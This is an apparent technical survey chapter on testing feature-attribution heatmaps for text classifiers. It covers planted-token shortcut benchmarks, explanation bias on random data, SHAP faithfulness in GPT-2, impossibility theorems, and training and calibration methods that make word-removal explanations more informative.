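To check whether a heatmap marks the right words, a tester needs to know which words the classifier used. Sarpong and Commey point out that human annotations can't supply this, because they record what people regard as evidence. Researchers therefore plant an artificial cue in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and then check whether an attribution method ranks it first.

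### Making a classifier depend on a cue

A classifier can ignore a cue added to its data. If every positive review contained the word "zebra", for example, it could still judge the reviews by their other words. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevent this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by reassigning the labels. When there are two possible labels, they keep each example's label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add a cue that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so a clearly higher accuracy means it uses the cue. At $r = 0.5$, the original content gives no information about the new label.

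They also found a flaw in an earlier test on photographs of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the label. A classifier trained on those photographs could reach high accuracy using either the background or the animal alone, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in text. They used short film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They inserted special tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data into copies of some texts, and set each copy's label by one of three rules:

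- **Single token:** one of two special tokens appears, and it determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the label depends on which comes first.

The rules with more than one token imitate real shortcuts. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also put lone special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label.

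The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For each of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, the researchers trained a recurrent network and a BERT classifier. On test texts that all contained the cue, each of these classifiers was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, a difference that only the planted cue could explain. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the classifiers had also learned the original task.

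These checks are most convincing for the single token. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes an image classifier that reached 100% training accuracy using only some of the planted objects. The same could happen with the token-in-context rule. The third token was present in every test text with a cue, so a classifier that ignored it would also have scored 100%. The lone tokens in the training data make this less likely, but neither accuracy check rules it out. An explanation that ranks only one of the two tokens highly might therefore be correct.

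### The best method depends on the model and the cue

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of a heatmap's top $k$ tokens that were planted, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens that matter (one or two). If only one of two planted tokens is in the top two, precision is 0.5. The table averages their results over the three datasets. "Gradient length" is the length of each token's gradient vector. Integrated Gradients explains the logit and starts from an unknown-word token for the recurrent network and a mask token for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts in which unknown-word tokens replace the removed words.

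| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Recurrent, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Recurrent, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
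| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Gradient length was the best choice for BERT and the worst for the recurrent network. In the recurrent network, gradient times input found the single token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule on IMDB. In the same network, gradient length found the single token in every IMDB review but in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments.

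Gradient times input probably did so badly on BERT because BERT rescales each token's vector as soon as it enters the network. The method estimates the effect of shrinking an embedding towards zero, and the rescaling cancels almost all of that change. Integrated Gradients starting from zero embeddings varies the embeddings in the same way, and its precision on BERT was identical to that of gradient times input in all nine cases.

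Minor settings also had large effects. For the single token in Wikipedia comments, Integrated Gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.69 when it explained the logit and at most 0.28 when it explained the probability. Saturation may be the reason, because the probability changes over only part of the path from the baseline to the input. With two labels, plain gradients rank tokens the same way whether they explain the logit or the probability.

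LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced words with unknown-word tokens than with mask tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen unknown-word tokens during fine-tuning but not mask tokens. Deleting words gave lower precision on average than either replacement. This agrees with the earlier evidence that unfamiliar gaps distort word scores.

Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. Gradient length's success on BERT is too large and consistent to dismiss, even though the method did poorly when trained classifiers were compared with partly randomised ones. A method can find a decisive cue and still give similar heatmaps before and after the top layers are randomised. But gradient length can't show which label the cue supports.

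### Cues that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer examining a new classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the developer's situation using image classifiers. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class for more than 85% of them. For a normal classifier, the figure was below 10%.

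The four gradient-based methods tested highlighted a visible tag. On the hand X-rays, their heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from normal classifiers, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the classifier used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

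A more basic limit is that a heatmap can't highlight a tag in an image that has none. Likewise, someone who inspects only reviews without numerical ratings will not see "3 out of 10" highlighted, however faithful the explanation method is.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier, with or without a warning about possible false cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. Among people who had no warning, it was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, including SmoothGrad heatmaps. The explanations made people more cautious but did not make them reject the classifier. With a warning, the median was still 3 for heatmaps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how much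 a classifier depends on a concept the user has named.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain information that people fail to notice. For each of three image cues, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another network to identify a classifier's group from its explanations, and tested it on classifiers it had not seen. From heatmaps alone, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the cue's class that did not contain the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. But the network had learned from many classifiers that relied on the same cue, so these results do not show that anyone could discover a cue they had never considered.

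Looking at many heatmaps together may be more promising. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) grouped film reviews by which words had high gradient lengths, without specifying the planted tokens in advance. One group contained all the artificial examples and nothing else. Grouping the reviews by the statistical association between words and labels put 226 of the 227 artificial examples into one group, but they made up only 22% of it. The cue was easy to find, though, because its two tokens together always determined the label.

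### Data with nothing to find

*Explanation Bias is a Product* reverses the design. Its artificial texts are random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so a classifier has no reason to prefer any word or position. One dataset uses a noun, a determiner and a full stop, another uses only full stops and commas, and the third uses a shuffled set of different punctuation marks. The researchers trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times on each dataset. The classifiers performed at chance level, as intended.

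For every test text, *Explanation Bias is a Product* records the top token from each of six attribution methods. Without bias, these top tokens would be spread evenly over positions and token types. The study measures bias as the Jensen-Shannon distance $\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, U)$ between the observed distribution $P$ and the even distribution $U$. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table shows the average over the six methods.

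| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias overall but more lexical bias. Plain gradients usually had the strongest position bias. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, their distance was 0.66, and the top token was very often the first one in the text. In the same setting, Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

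The methods gave different results on the same trained classifiers, so the classifiers alone can't explain the preferences. The distances also depend on the classifiers, because a classifier trained on random labels still responds to its input in some accidental way, and a faithful explanation would reflect that. Preferences left over from pretraining could also contribute.

The usual deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the problem. Both scores were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients, because removing tokens hardly changed these classifiers' outputs.

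A second experiment used real sentences. Each text contained either three sentences that stated a cause and effect or three that did not, in all six possible orders. The classifiers detected causal texts almost perfectly. Across the orders, each sentence position should have held the top word equally often, but BERT's explanations placed it in the last sentence slightly too often, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT was less biased overall, but on causal texts the distance was 0.11 for a version of SHAP and only 0.01 for LIME.

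Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most of the tests without a signal, but gradient lengths identified BERT's planted cues best. Both results can hold if a decisive cue outweighs the method's biases and a weak one does not. A heatmap always has a darkest word, so its appearance alone doesn't show whether that word reflects a decisive cue or the method's bias.

### Changing features inside GPT-2

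A tester can also check scores by changing a network's internal numbers directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the numbers at one layer into 32,768 features. They then trained two small sentiment classifiers on these features, one linear and one with a hidden layer, and explained both with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a form of gradient times input.

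They then set one feature at a time to zero, or increased it, and measured the change in the gap between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". They calculated two rank correlations between the features' scores and these effects. The importance correlation uses only the sizes of the scores and effects, while the direction correlation also uses their signs. For example, if increasing one feature changes the gap by +2 and increasing another changes it by −1, scores of −0.9 and 0.4 would rank their importance correctly but get both directions wrong.

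For 116 selected features, the linear classifier's SHAP scores correlated with the effects at 0.26 for importance and −0.05 for direction. Its raw weights correlated more strongly for direction (0.41) than for importance (0.10). For the classifier with a hidden layer, SHAP's correlations were 0.28 for importance and −0.16 for direction, but the correlation for direction was not statistically significant. The three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 on that classifier, so agreement between them was poor evidence that their scores were accurate for GPT-2.

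SHAP's failure on direction is less surprising than it looks, because these scores were averages over 2,000 texts. For the linear classifier, the averaged score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its mean in the texts explained and $\mu_j$ its mean in 100 reference texts. Both sets of texts come from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling error, and its sign is close to arbitrary. Multiplying by it scrambles the sign of $w_j$, which the raw weights keep.

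This is a good argument against averaging signed scores, but not against using SHAP on single texts. Among the features active in a given text, the scores for that text predicted direction better than the averages, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09 for the two classifiers. For the classifier with a hidden layer, the averages predicted importance better than the single-text scores, at 0.37 against 0.08.

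The scores also explain classifiers trained on GPT-2's features, while the effects are measured on GPT-2's own next-word predictions. The linear classifier was only 76% accurate. A feature could matter to one system but not the other, so weak correlations may partly reflect this mismatch.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also used edits with a known effect. In one group they appended a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in the other they deleted the only sentiment word. They calculated the probability that a feature changed by the edit would score higher than an unchanged one. For SHAP this was 0.79 after an insertion but 0.52 after a deletion, where chance is 0.5. They conclude that the scores detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. The position of the edits could also explain the difference, because the inserted words came at the end of the sentence, next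 to the token at which the scores were calculated, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Experiments can only test particular models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

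The problem appears with a single input. Suppose two models both return 0.9 for the actual input and 0.5 for the reference input. A complete method must give the input a score of 0.4 (0.9 minus 0.5) in both models. Yet a small increase in the input could raise one model's output and lower the other's.

The theorem generalises this example. A user sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that the user decides correctly. Sensitivity is the same for the second. For every possible rule for reading the scores,

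$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule has a better trade-off than random guessing. The proof shows that, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both, because adjusting the model's outputs far from the actual input can give the score the chosen value.

Two conditions apply. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, do not.

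The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP could still be useful for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the images.

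The theorem only partly fits text. It covers small changes to the numbers in an embedding, but a word is either present or absent, with no values in between. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A related failure occurs even with only two values, in which SHAP could not distinguish an invented classifier that needed both "wonderful" and "funny" from one that needed either.

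These results leave simpler methods available for precise questions. The gradient always distinguishes a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the change is small enough. For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, $n$ runs can detect a sensitivity of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ with no false alarms and

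$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs detect it with probability 0.92. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. For text, a user who wants to know whether the prediction would stay the same without one word can delete that word and rerun the model. Leave-one-out does this, although the result applies only to the chosen replacement rule.

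In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a separate limit on ranking correlated features. If equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking that places one above the other must disagree with some of those models. They recommend averaging importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable. The averaged scores give a stable description of the data but no longer explain any single classifier.

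### From planted cues to natural ones

Nobody can directly measure how well success on planted cues carries over to natural ones because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the false cues that people want to find in natural data are by definition unknown. The planted-token results give some reason for caution, since success did not always carry over even from one artificial rule to a slightly harder one.

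Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier planted cues as too extreme and use a more natural one. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor with the "negative" one lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled every review containing the name linked to the opposite sentiment.

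At the lower frequency, the classifier still got many of those reviews right, so the name did not always decide the label. A faithful heatmap therefore need not rank the name first in every review, but precision, as Bastings and colleagues define it, would wrongly give the heatmap a lower score when it doesn't. Testers need to measure how much the name affects each prediction, for example by swapping it for a neutral name.

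Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the cue inside the network. They gave GPT-2 positive reviews with a neutral name, but replaced some of its internal values with those from the same reviews with the "negative" actor. Replacing the values along one route, from an early layer to a few late attention heads, reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the model relies on the name than a dark word on a heatmap. Switching off such heads also greatly reduced the effect of the names.

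Some natural cues are not words. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) groups text shortcuts into word occurrence, writing style and concepts, with an adjustable strength for each. If a classifier relies on a formal style, no single token is the correct answer, and the pattern may be hard to see in a ranking of tokens even if every score is accurate. Bastings and colleagues limited their tests to cues made of particular tokens for a similar reason.

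An explanation method's failure to find a planted cue is more informative than its success, because a decisive token should be easy to find. A method that misses one in a BERT classifier is a poor choice for finding subtler cues there. Developers can make the test more relevant by planting the kind of cue they suspect in their own data and training their own type of model on the altered data. If a heatmap of the real classifier then highlights a similar cue, they can replace that cue in many texts and count how often the predicted label changes.

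## Training models so that removing words is informative

Ordinary training almost never includes texts with words missing, so the classifier doesn't learn how confident to be about them. A developer who can still train the classifier can add such texts and choose their target outputs. Published methods differ mainly in that choice. Some train the classifier to give equal probabilities or to abstain, while others keep the label of the complete text. Calibration leaves the network unchanged and corrects its probabilities afterwards.

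### Rewarding doubt on reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues used input reduction to generate training data. They ran the beam search on every training example, collected all the shortest versions into a set $\tilde{X}$, and fine-tuned the existing model to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \ln p(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{X}} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The first sum is the usual log-likelihood of the correct labels. The second is the total entropy $H$ of the model's output probabilities on the reduced inputs, so it grows as those probabilities become more equal. With two labels, the entropy is 0.20 at a confidence of 0.95 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 0.5. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two batches of reduced ones.

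This entropy regularisation hardly reduced accuracy. The SQuAD score rose from 77.41 to 78.03, the SNLI score stayed within 0.01 points of its original value, and the VQA score fell by 0.07. When Feng and colleagues ran input reduction again, the fine-tuned models needed more words to keep the same predictions. The average reduced length rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. Input reduction had earlier cut the question about Astor's money to "did". It now stopped at "spend Astor money on", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. It had also cut "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" to "Who the defeat the", but now stopped at "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game".

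New groups of crowd workers then judged the new fragments. On SQuAD, their F1 score was 51.61, up from 31.72 on the old fragments. The table gives each result with its change in points.

| Task | Human accuracy on new fragments | Change | Preferred to random deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 51.61 | +19.89 | 62.75% | +9.05 |
| VQA | 51.85% | +11.25 | 61.88% | +0.28 |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37% | +4.71 | 50.62% | +8.31 |
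| SNLI, neutral | 50.50% | −2.16 | 58.94% | +8.30 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90% | +3.30 | 56.92% | +7.05 |

People do better on longer fragments regardless of which words remain, so the rise in accuracy does not prove that the model now depends on better words. The preference test is more informative because it compared the new fragments with random ones of the same length. Preference for the search's fragments rose by 7 to 9 points on SQuAD and SNLI but hardly changed on VQA. The repair was weak on SNLI. For example, the search had previously reduced the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". It now stopped at "two man dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction with a confidence of 0.717.

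As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs shortened to the same lengths by deleting random words. This improved neither the accuracy nor the reduced lengths, so training on short inputs is not enough by itself. Perhaps models rarely give confident answers to random fragments, which would leave the penalty little to correct. However, the main experiment used the same search to produce the training fragments and to measure the improvement, so the models may have learned to resist that search without becoming more cautious about other damaged texts.

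### Refusing to label nonsense

Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a wider range of damage. They applied all nine of their transformations to half of the training examples and continued training with an entropy penalty. Their formula adds the entropy to a loss that training minimises, which would reward confidence. The sign must be a misprint, because the classifiers became much less certain on damaged texts. Only about 35% of their predictions on those texts still matched their predictions on the original texts.

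They also tried a reject option, an extra label called "invalid" that the classifier learns like any other. To compare the two approaches, they had the penalised classifier reject any text on which its confidence fell below a threshold.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy with penalty and threshold | Nonsense caught | Accuracy with extra label | Nonsense caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 86.1% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 97.1% |
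| SNLI | 90.9% | 89.7% | 93.5% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| QQP | 90.7% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| MRPC | 89.5% | 88.2% | 99.4% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

Both methods catch far more nonsense than a threshold on the original classifier, which never caught more than 58%, and the extra label catches the most. Gupta and colleagues write in their abstract that the extra label causes no drop in performance. This is true for SNLI, but performance fell by 1.9 points on MNLI and 1.3 on SST-2.

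These classifiers had trained on the same nine kinds of damage that the test contained. When Gupta and colleagues trained the extra label on one kind at a time, its success on the other kinds varied. A classifier trained to reject shuffled sentences caught over 99% of sorted ones but only 33% of sentences that had lost the less important half of their words. A classifier trained on deletions caught 95% of deletions and 94% of shuffled sentences, but only 42% of the broken phrases from the translation program. Since attribution methods delete or mask words, a classifier that has learned to reject only shuffled text would be of little help to them.

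A reject option can also make a heatmap worse. Suppose a classifier gives "Slow start, but wonderful and funny" probabilities of 0.94 for "positive", 0.05 for "negative" and 0.01 for "invalid". Removing "and" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the probabilities become 0.47, 0.03 and 0.50. Leave-one-out then gives "and" a score of 0.47, although the word carries no sentiment. The developer can still use the "invalid" output to avoid showing users labels for garbage, but ignore it when scoring words and rescale the other two probabilities to sum to 1, so that the scores reflect only the real labels. The probability of "positive" is then 0.95 with "and" and 0.94 without it, so the word scores about 0.01.

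### Keeping the original label

Hase and colleagues use what they call counterfactual training, in which each text appears twice in its batch, once complete and once with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens kept. Both copies have the same label. The researchers choose the tokens at random because computing explanations during training could take hundreds or thousands of runs per text.

Training this way doubles the batch size and lowers accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but the classifiers handle missing words much better. With BERT on SNLI, accuracy on texts with random tokens removed rose by as much as 22.9 points. The only significant difference that remained among the replacement rules was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were missing. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask, the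 mask token or plain deletion for classifiers trained this way.

The labels on the copies look like a mistake. A positive review might be cut to "of the" and keep its label, so training rewards the classifier for classifying those two words as positive. This seems to encourage the confidence on fragments that entropy regularisation penalises.

The answer depends on how often the same fragment occurs with different labels. Let $q$ be the share of "of the" fragments that come from positive reviews, and let $p$ be the probability of "positive" that the classifier returns for them. Its average loss on these fragments is

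$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If positive and negative reviews leave this fragment equally often, the best output is 0.5, even though every single copy has a definite label. The conflicting labels also stop the logits from growing without limit, because extreme confidence in either label would be very costly on the copies with the other one.

Suppose 60% of the reviews in a dataset are positive, "of the" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, and 90% of the fragments that contain only "wonderful" come from positive reviews. The target outputs for "of the" and "wonderful" then depend on which repair is used.

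| Training method | Assumption about incomplete text | Target for "of the" | Target for "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularisation | It supports no label | 0.50 positive | 0.50 positive |
| Extra label | It is outside the task | "Invalid" | "Invalid" |
| Counterfactual training | It supports each label as often as the data show | 0.60 positive | 0.90 positive |

The first two targets apply if the developer includes these fragments among the damaged examples. Equal probabilities make sense for SQuAD, where a one-word question supports no particular answer, but less so for sentiment, because they train the classifier to ignore the evidence in "wonderful". They are also wrong for a blank text when one label is more common than the other. The third target is the best of these for word scores, because a fall in confidence would then match the evidence the deleted word provided.

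A real network may not reach that target. No two long reviews share the same hundred random words, so a large network could memorise the label of each such fragment and become overconfident without ever training on a conflicting example. Short texts produce more conflicts, which may be one reason why the best fragments lost far more confidence after counterfactual training on SNLI, with its 24-word examples, than on the datasets with long documents. The gain of 22.9 points doesn't show whether the network reached the target either, because it measures accuracy. A classifier that is right on 70% of damaged texts could have a confidence of 0.70 or 0.99 on them.

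The copies keep between 5% and 50% of the tokens, so they include neither the blank text that SHAP starts from nor the nearly complete texts that leave-one-out uses. The nearly complete texts at least fall between the copies and the full texts, both of which the classifier was trained on. Leave-one-out will still give redundant words low scores, however well the classifier handles missing words.

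### What calibration changes

Temperature scaling is much cheaper than retraining, but its effect on word scores depends on the attribution method. With two labels, confidence in the predicted label is a function of the margin $m$ between the logits:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(x)/T}}$$

Leave-one-out ranks words by how low the confidence falls when each is removed. Since the confidence $f$ rises with the margin $m$ at every positive temperature $T$, changing $T$ changes the sizes of the scores but not their ranking. In the earlier example, where "wonderful" and "funny" each add 4 to the margin, raising $T$ from 1 to 3 raises each word's score from 0.018 to 0.14. The higher temperature makes the heatmap easier to compare with others but cannot correct the order of its words.

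With three or more labels, changing the temperature $T$ can change the order of words by importance. Suppose that removing one word leaves the predicted label's logit 0.5 above the second-highest and far above the third, while removing another word leaves it 1.5 above both other logits. At $T = 1$, the confidence is 0.62 without the first word and 0.69 without the second, so the first word looks more important. At $T = 3$, the confidences are 0.54 and 0.45, so the second word looks more important.

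SHAP rankings can change even with two labels, because SHAP averages differences from several parts of the curve. In a text with three words A, B and C, the difference between the SHAP scores of A and B is

$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A) - v(B)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(AC) - v(BC)\bigr]$$

where $v$ is the confidence when only the listed words are present. The table uses invented margins.

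| Words present | Margin | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.583 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.982 | 0.791 |
| B and C | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.935 |

At $T = 1$, A scores 0.11 more than B because saturation hides B's advantage when C is present. At $T = 3$, that advantage becomes visible, and A scores 0.03 less than B. A temperature of 3 is plausible, since Gupta and colleagues fitted 3.21 for RoBERTa on MNLI. LIME also fits one score per word to outputs from many damaged texts, so its rankings can change for the same reason.

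*Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) measured how calibration affects heatmaps for image classifiers with 100 or more labels. Across five combinations of network and dataset, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 0.07–0.20 to below 0.05. The heatmaps changed for all four attribution methods tested. They changed most for RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the region whose removal lowers the confidence most. They changed less for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The study did not include LIME or SHAP.

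Calibration also improved deletion-test results for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. The test blurred pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the confidence fell as a share of its starting value. A higher temperature changes the shape of that curve even if the order of the pixels stays the same, so the comparison may be unfair. However, random orders gave similar curves before and after calibration, which makes it less likely that the temperature alone produced the gain. The study also tested Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible correction, which had a larger effect. But that method can change the predicted label, and then the new heatmap explains a different decision.

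### A separate temperature for damaged inputs

Developers usually fit a temperature on complete inputs, while SHAP and LIME mostly use incomplete ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed what this mismatch does to explanations. They define the predictive power $v(S)$ of a set of features $S$ as the fall in the average loss when the model sees those features instead of a blank input. For the negative log-likelihood they prove that

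$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S;\, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the output on a blank input, $f_\varnothing$, is from the real proportions of the labels, $P_Y$. If the blank input is fixed, this term is the same for every set, so it does not affect comparisons between sets. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the output on $S$ reduces uncertainty about the true label $Y$. The third is the calibration error on inputs where only $S$ is visible, expressed as a KL divergence.

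The third term can make an informative word position look harmful. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, the classifier returns 0.5 for a blank text, and it is right 80% of the time when it sees a particular word position. That position provides 0.193 units of information. If the classifier's confidence is always 0.80, the calibration error is zero and the predictive power is 0.193. If its confidence is always 0.99, the calibration error is 0.429 and the predictive power falls to −0.236, because confident mistakes incur a large penalty.

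The theorem concerns averages over a whole dataset with known labels. For a single explanation, Decker and colleagues compare the actual scores $\phi$ with the scores $\phi^*$ that a perfectly calibrated version of the model would give. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for an input with $d$ features,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

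where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all the ways of removing features. This bound is too loose to say much about a heatmap. SHAP scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left side can never exceed 4. At $\delta = 0.05$ the second term on the right is already 4.9, and better calibration doesn't reduce it. Even a perfectly calibrated model, whose scores equal $\phi^*$ by definition, gets the same 4.9. The case for calibrating single explanations therefore rests on experiments.

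The proposed remedy, ReCalX, groups altered inputs by the share of features removed, usually into ten bins, and fits a temperature for each bin. The developer takes a few hundred labelled examples, removes random features from them and chooses the temperature that minimises the loss in each bin. The order of the labels stays the same for any given input, so no prediction changes.

ReCalX reduced calibration errors far more than ordinary temperature scaling did. For a vision transformer with parts of the image blacked out, the largest calibration error was 0.262 without correction. Ordinary scaling, which used a single temperature fitted on intact images, raised it to 0.306, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.008. ReCalX reduced the largest error by 80% to 97% across the image models and by 7% to 92% on tabular data.

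ReCalX also changed the explanations. On an electricity dataset, Decker and colleagues ranked features by SHAP with and without ReCalX, removed the top three in each ranking and retrained the network. The loss rose by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. On images, LIME and SHAP heatmaps became more stable under small changes to the input. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also compared heatmaps with the regions people considered important. For the image network DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 with SHAP and from 0.193 to 0.210 with LIME.

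An explanation's agreement with human judgments is evidence that it is plausible, and removing words and retraining the model measures the information in the dataset. ReCalX fits its temperatures to the true labels, so its scores could match the dataset more closely without reflecting the original network any better. Decker and colleagues correctly argue that the correction preserves the information in the network's outputs, but someone who wants to know how the uncorrected probability responds to a missing word should run the uncorrected classifier.

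All of these experiments use images or tables, and the earlier paper lists natural language as future work. In two-label text classification, ReCalX would not change a leave-one-out ranking, because every altered text has exactly one word missing and gets the same temperature, but it could change SHAP and LIME rankings. It would also give equally short fragments the same temperature, even "wonderful" and "of" on their own. A temperature can only move probabilities closer together or further apart, so if a classifier favours "positive" on a blank text when most reviews are negative, no temperature will make it favour "negative".

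### Masking throughout training

Masking can also be part of a model's main training. According to Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a 2024 paper by Madsen and others used masking during fine-tuning, so that the model would already have seen masked words when someone computed word scores. Guide Labs extended the idea to pretraining with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. They argue that pretraining shapes a model's internal representations from the start, whereas fine-tuning has to rearrange existing ones.

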